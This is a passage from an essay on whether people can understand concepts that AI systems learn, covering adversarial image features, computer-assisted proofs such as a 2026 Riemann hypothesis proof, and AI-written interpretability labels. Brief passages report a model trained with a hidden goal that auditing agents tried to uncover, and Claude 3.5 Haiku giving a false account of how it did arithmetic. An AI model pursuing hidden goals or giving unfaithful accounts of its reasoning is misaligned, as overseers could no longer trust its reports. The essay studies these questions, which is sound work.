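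People can also predict a model's outputs without understanding its mechanism. Popowski and colleagues say they measure whether people can anticipate outputs, regardless of how the model produces them. Someone who expects the well-written post to win has learned which human concept the language model approximates, but not how the model computes it or where it will go wrong. About 8% of participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. For instance, when the algorithm sorted posts by likes, people could do well by looking at retweets, because popular posts have many of both.

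Most people failed to work out the comma algorithm's rule from examples, even though a child could have learned it from one sentence. Cases like this could mislead anyone looking for alien concepts, because a pattern that baffles people may be an ordinary one they didn't think to look for.

### Patterns that classifiers use and people don't see

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from programs that classify photographs. Since 2013 researchers have known that changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a cat for something else. Such changes can have a large effect because they add up across the image. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is between 0 and 1, and a classifier multiplies each one by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds up the results. Raising the numbers with a weight of 1 by 0.01 and lowering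 the others by the same amount increases the total by about 31.

Most people regarded these adversarial examples as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were responding to real patterns. For a two-way classification with labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is *robustly* useful if this remains true after the worst small change $\delta$ that anyone could make to the image:

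$$\text{average of } \min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta) > 0$$

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is informative about ordinary photographs and easy to disrupt.

To show that such features exist, they altered each training photograph very slightly, until an existing network put it in the wrong category, and then changed its label to match. In the strictest version, each category always received the same wrong label, as if every cat were labelled "dog". To a person, the pictures just looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got about 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. A person who learned from the same pictures would have called every cat a dog and scored close to zero. The new network must have learned from patterns that people couldn't see, and those patterns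 must also occur in unaltered photographs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as a case of networks relying on concepts that are not obvious to humans. It is a serious example because the patterns carry information, the network uses them, and nobody has a short description of most of them.

People may be able to see some of the patterns a network uses to classify images. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people images designed to fool a network and asked them to guess which label the network had given. People did better than chance in a series of experiments, but some of the images contained plainly visible patterns, such as the stripes that led a network to label an image "school bus". In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that the agreement between people and networks was much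 weaker and depended heavily on which images and labels the experimenters had picked.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They changed images by as little as 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, then asked people which of two pictures looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat, even when neither picture showed one. People chose the picture that the researchers had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. So human vision responds a little to some of the patterns that machine vision uses, but that is much less than being able to recognise those patterns or say what they are.

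It is also uncertain how general the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns were much less useful when networks learned from images by other methods, such as filling in missing parts. That makes them look more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training than facts about cats that people have missed.

Even if the patterns are real and general, people's inability to see them doesn't show that people can't form concepts of them. A computer can amplify an invisible pattern until it is visible, and Ilyas and colleagues could define these features, build a data set from them and predict what a network would learn from it. The description they lack may turn out to be a list of thousands of faint correlations between pixels. Such a theory would be unsurveyable, though people could follow each part of it.

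### Why failed lessons don't prove closure

A concept is learnable if at least one person can learn it by at least one method. It is closed to people only if everyone would fail by every method, including those that nobody has invented yet, so no number of failures can show that a concept is closed. One grandmaster who learns a concept is enough to show that it is learnable, as long as the test shows that he learned the concept itself and not something that merely goes along with it.

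The preprint by Schut and colleagues describes a failure of this kind. AlphaZero was behind in material and played to gain space instead of winning the material back. The grandmaster found the program's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a puzzle afterwards he rejected the right move because of a reply that AlphaZero evaluated as harmless. The researchers conclude that he hadn't learned the concept, and suggest that it may be inherently difficult or require more examples. Four puzzles before the lesson and four after are too few to tell which explanation is right.

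Failures still count for something, and how much depends on how good the teaching was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain concept is unlearnable. If a short lesson would get across only one learnable concept in ten, its failure raises that figure to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 11\%$$

If a long course would successfully teach eight in ten learnable concepts, its failure raises the probability that people can't learn the concept from 10% to $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) \approx 36\%$. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real success rate of any method for teaching machine concepts. Repeated failures are weaker evidence than the formula suggests if the methods share a flaw, such as relying on examples without an explanation.

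This asymmetry lets optimists unfairly dismiss every failure by saying that a better teacher might have succeeded, so no evidence could count against them. People don't reason this way about animals. It is reasonable to believe that no lesson could teach an armadillo arithmetic, even though nobody has proved it, because armadillos show no sign of grasping even the simplest parts and biologists know something about why.

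To show convincingly that people cannot learn a concept a model uses, researchers would first have to find a pattern that affects the model's behaviour and that nobody can describe. They would also have to show that other networks learn it easily from examples, to establish that there is something general to learn. Experts with good tools and years of practice would then have to fail to learn it, preferably in a way that a theory of human learning had predicted. Schut and colleagues' design could be a starting point, since it already measures how well a network learns each concept. The grandmasters in that study got worse on two concepts, and nobody has yet retested those concepts with more puzzles, more players and more time.

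## Whether a theory that only machines can follow is human understanding

Suppose no chess player could learn one of AlphaZero's concepts, but other programs could learn it easily. Or suppose the full account of a language model ran to a billion statements and only a computer had read them all. In either case a true theory would exist, and people could ask the machine about it. Since the 1970s, when a computer first did an essential part of a famous proof, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about whether this would count as human understanding.

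### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They assumed the opposite, that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. It can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that region with one of its neighbours would produce a smaller map, so four colours would be enough. After the two regions were separated again, the three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the region.

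Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out every arrangement on the list by more complicated reasoning of the same kind, so no such map exists. The check took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody has repeated all of it by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted argument for the four-color theorem was really a proof. He thought mathematicians accept proofs because they can survey them, going through the argument and seeing that each step follows. Nobody can do that for this argument, so mathematicians also rely on evidence that the computer works, much as a chemist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon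 says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof. That seems right, but people can know that a proof exists and still want to understand why the theorem is true. The mathematician William Thurston, quoted in Collas (2026), wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce "human understanding". He thought the four-colour controversy came mostly from a wish for that understanding and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

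Appel and Haken understood a lot about their proof. They knew why a finite list was enough and what the computer was testing, and a patient person could follow any single case, though no one could survey the whole proof. Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked the entire argument, including the parts that people had written.

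Computer simulations raise a similar problem. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if the person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result. He called it *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know all of this. A climate scientist who wrote every equation in a simulation may still be unable to follow the arithmetic that produces the forecast.

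Essential opacity is a weaker condition than cognitive closure, though both depend on what kind of mind is involved. Nobody could go through all the arithmetic in a climate simulation, yet people have a true theory of the climate and know how the simulation applies it. A large neural network is essentially opaque in the same way, which leaves open whether people can form a shorter true theory of what it does.

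### Proofs that arrive before their explanations

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Some were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

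About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Having one computer check another's work is less circular than it may seem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking and, unlike a language model, follows fixed logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

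A Lean proof shows that a result is true, but it may not help anyone see why. Even a proof in ordinary prose can fail to explain this. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and the result simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), Kim told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarizes the same Financial Times article, adds that nobody had yet verified it.

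Many of the manuscripts are badly written, but that is a poor reason to think their ideas are beyond people. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI garbage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). One manuscript took 49 pages to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł, also at New York University, called OpenAI's papers on the hypothesis horribly written, but said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page.

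The proof a computer checks may also differ from the one people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution consisted of a paper and a computer-checked proof in Lean. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to what the paper describes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, anyone who trusted the paper because of the code was relying on a check of something other than the paper's argument. People run the same risk with a neural network if they accept a readable account of its mechanism because the network's answers are right.

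### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The most extreme example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional written proof. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument.

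Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). He first claimed that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading 60,000 pages at 50 pages a day would take more than three years.

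Only part of that length comes from Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. Assuming 40 lines per page, 60,000 pages hold 2.4 million lines, so the factor is about seven. Removing unnecessary steps made far more difference. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of its original length.

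People also began to explain the proof. Within two days Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had produced a 265-page guide to it with some help from AI, though a central step depended on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which drew on his guide and on someone else's simplification of the code. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes it as an accessible account of the proof's logical core. The note presumably relies on a lot that it doesn't explain, so specialists may need much longer to understand the whole argument. But anyone who called the proof incomprehensible in November would have been judging only the machine's first version.

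The example doesn't show that people can understand everything machines discover. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, regards the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had already built. A network's mechanisms need not use concepts people already have. Alpöge had also released something that others could check and simplify. Hundreds of specialists badly wanted to know how it worked, and few mechanisms in a language model will attract that much attention.

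The mathematician Terence Tao thinks the right test of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. Appel and Haken could have passed that test in 1976 with their proof of the four color theorem, even though they had not read the computer's work. The test is also reasonable for an explanation of a neural network. The speaker could use a computer for the arithmetic but would have to understand each question and know which calculation would answer it.

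### AI systems that explain other AI systems

Interpretability researchers already need machines to write many of their explanations. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million patterns, too many for people to label by hand.

In 2023 OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a new text, without seeing the real activity. They then compared the predictions with the real activity, scoring a perfect match as 1. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. The scores were low partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them.

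A label can score highly and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds only to years in the 1990s, and a text of 1,000 words contains ten such years and two others. If the score is the ordinary correlation, the label "years" gets 0.91, because it is right about every word except those two. But a user who relied on the label would wrongly expect the neuron to respond to years outside the 1990s.

Jing Huang and colleagues, also in 2023, checked whether GPT-2 XL's neurons responded to everything their labels described and to nothing else. Even the labels with the best scores had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the labels suggested. Newer models probably write better labels than GPT-4 did, but any label still needs both tests.

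Research agents also choose the experiments. In 2025 Anthropic gave agents a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. The researchers knew the answer, so they could tell which reports to believe. With an ordinary model nobody would know, and a system that succeeds 42% of the time would leave people with many plausible reports to check. The reports could still save them a lot of work if each one proposed an experiment they could run.

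A model might also explain itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should act as a teacher, to give users a better idea of how it works. It would talk with a user, keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question.

Kim and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had only four example puzzles per concept and no explanation. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk to a player, detect that she understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and choose its next puzzle accordingly. If some concepts only seem unlearnable because the lessons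 are bad, this kind of teaching could help people learn them.

A serious weakness of the proposal, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, is that a model's fluent reasons need not match the computation that produced its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, confidently said that it carried the 1 when it had computed the sum another way, so its explanation would have misled anyone trying to learn its method. The paper adds that each explanation depends on the course of the conversation, so researchers can't easily repeat it or compare it with another.

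Kim and colleagues accept most of this. They say their approach may miss important behaviours and may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives its users. They also suggest that researchers could suppress or amplify parts of a model while asking it what had changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A model that gave false explanations would then have to keep them consistent with what the researchers could see. This is promising because the evidence would no longer come only from the model, but Kim and colleagues present it only as an idea for future work.

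### Who has to hold the theory?

A theory can be understood by one person, spread across a community, or followed only by machines, and which of these is true of it can change over time.

| Who holds it | Example in mathematics | Example for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One person | The half-page argument for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Modular addition as rotation around a circle |
| A community, in parts | A long proof that specialists have divided among themselves | An account of a large model that many teams share |
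| Only machines | The 17 million lines on the day Alpöge released them | Millions of labels that no person has read or tested |

A theory that one person grasps clearly counts as human understanding. A theory that a community holds in parts should count too, since otherwise it would be hard to claim that humans understand how to build an airliner. Boudry and colleagues call this "distributed comprehension", a phrase they borrow from Dennett, and repeat his complaint that people reject the idea only out of prejudice in favour of the lone genius.

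Even with an expert for each part, somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides Alpöge's argument into 14 components and finds one hard estimate in the middle. Number theorists can work on where the estimate comes from while others study how the hypothesis follows from it, as long as they agree on what the estimate is. Nobody knows whether a large language model can be divided in a similar way.

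When only machines can follow a theory, people may still know a fact it establishes. On 21 November, people could state the Riemann hypothesis, run a checker on the proof and use the result in their own work, though hardly anyone could say why it was true. Similarly, a machine might one day prove that a network never gives a certain output. People would then know something useful about the network without having a theory of its mechanism.

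Computers extend human access to a theory when people use them to state, test or apply it, but not when they merely contain it. An optimist could object that a scaffolded mind includes its computers, so a theory in a computer is already in an extended human mind. But this would make the optimist's position true by definition. If people automatically understood whatever their machines could process, they would have understood every neural network as soon as they ran it.

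People may be able to understand a theory that only machines have followed so far. When Alpöge released the 17 million lines, even he did not understand all the arguments in them, but within two weeks other mathematicians had published a long guide and a six-page account.

### An instrument or a witness

According to Boudry and colleagues, people can keep extending their aids to understanding with no limit in sight, and AI systems that explain things look like a powerful addition. But a machine explainer may be less like a telescope than like Tymoczko's Simon. If people accept an explanation only because a clever system gave it, they have testimony that the theory is true but may not understand it.

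Testimony can be a good source of knowledge. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because someone told them, but that testimony traces back to astronomers who can explain the evidence and answer questions. If only a machine could follow the theory of another machine, no person could explain the evidence for that theory or answer questions about it.

People have good reasons to treat Lean's kernel as an instrument. It is short, it does one job by rules that people wrote, and they can compare it with other versions. None of this holds for a language model that explains another language model. The explainer is itself a network that nobody fully understands, and explaining it would require another explainer. Checking with a second model is also weaker than running a second kernel, because two models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake.

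The best solution is to test explanations without trusting their source. Researchers confirmed the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku by intervening on it, and they could run the same experiment if an AI had suggested the explanation. Finding a good explanation is often much harder than checking one, so people could use explanations from a far more capable AI and still check them themselves.

That only works for claims that people know how to check. In the Riemann case, the verifiers first checked that Alpöge had proved the right statement, by comparing it with a definition in Mathlib that experts had reviewed. Researchers can state and prove some simple properties of small networks, such as that no tiny change to a certain photograph will alter its label. But nobody has a comparable definition of "this model never deceives its users", so a checker would have nothing to compare a proof with.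 And an experiment on a few hundred inputs can't rule out a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger.

It is harder to tell whether people understand a theory when the explainer adapts to its listener. Parents who tell a child that the stork brings babies adapt their explanation to what the child can follow. The child finds it satisfying and cannot tell what is missing. A model trained to give explanations people find clear could do something similar without intending to deceive, because it would learn which simplifications people accept.

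Some mathematicians already have a sensible way of dealing with machine explanations. According to Superinteressante, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales starts by asking an AI for the new ideas and overall picture of its proof, rather than reading the proof itself, and then tries to fill in the details on his own. At first he has to take the proof on trust, but each detail he works out replaces some of that trust with his own understanding. To understand a large neural network this way, people would have to divide the details among many teams, and they don't yet have a reliable way to tell which details they can safely leave to the machine.
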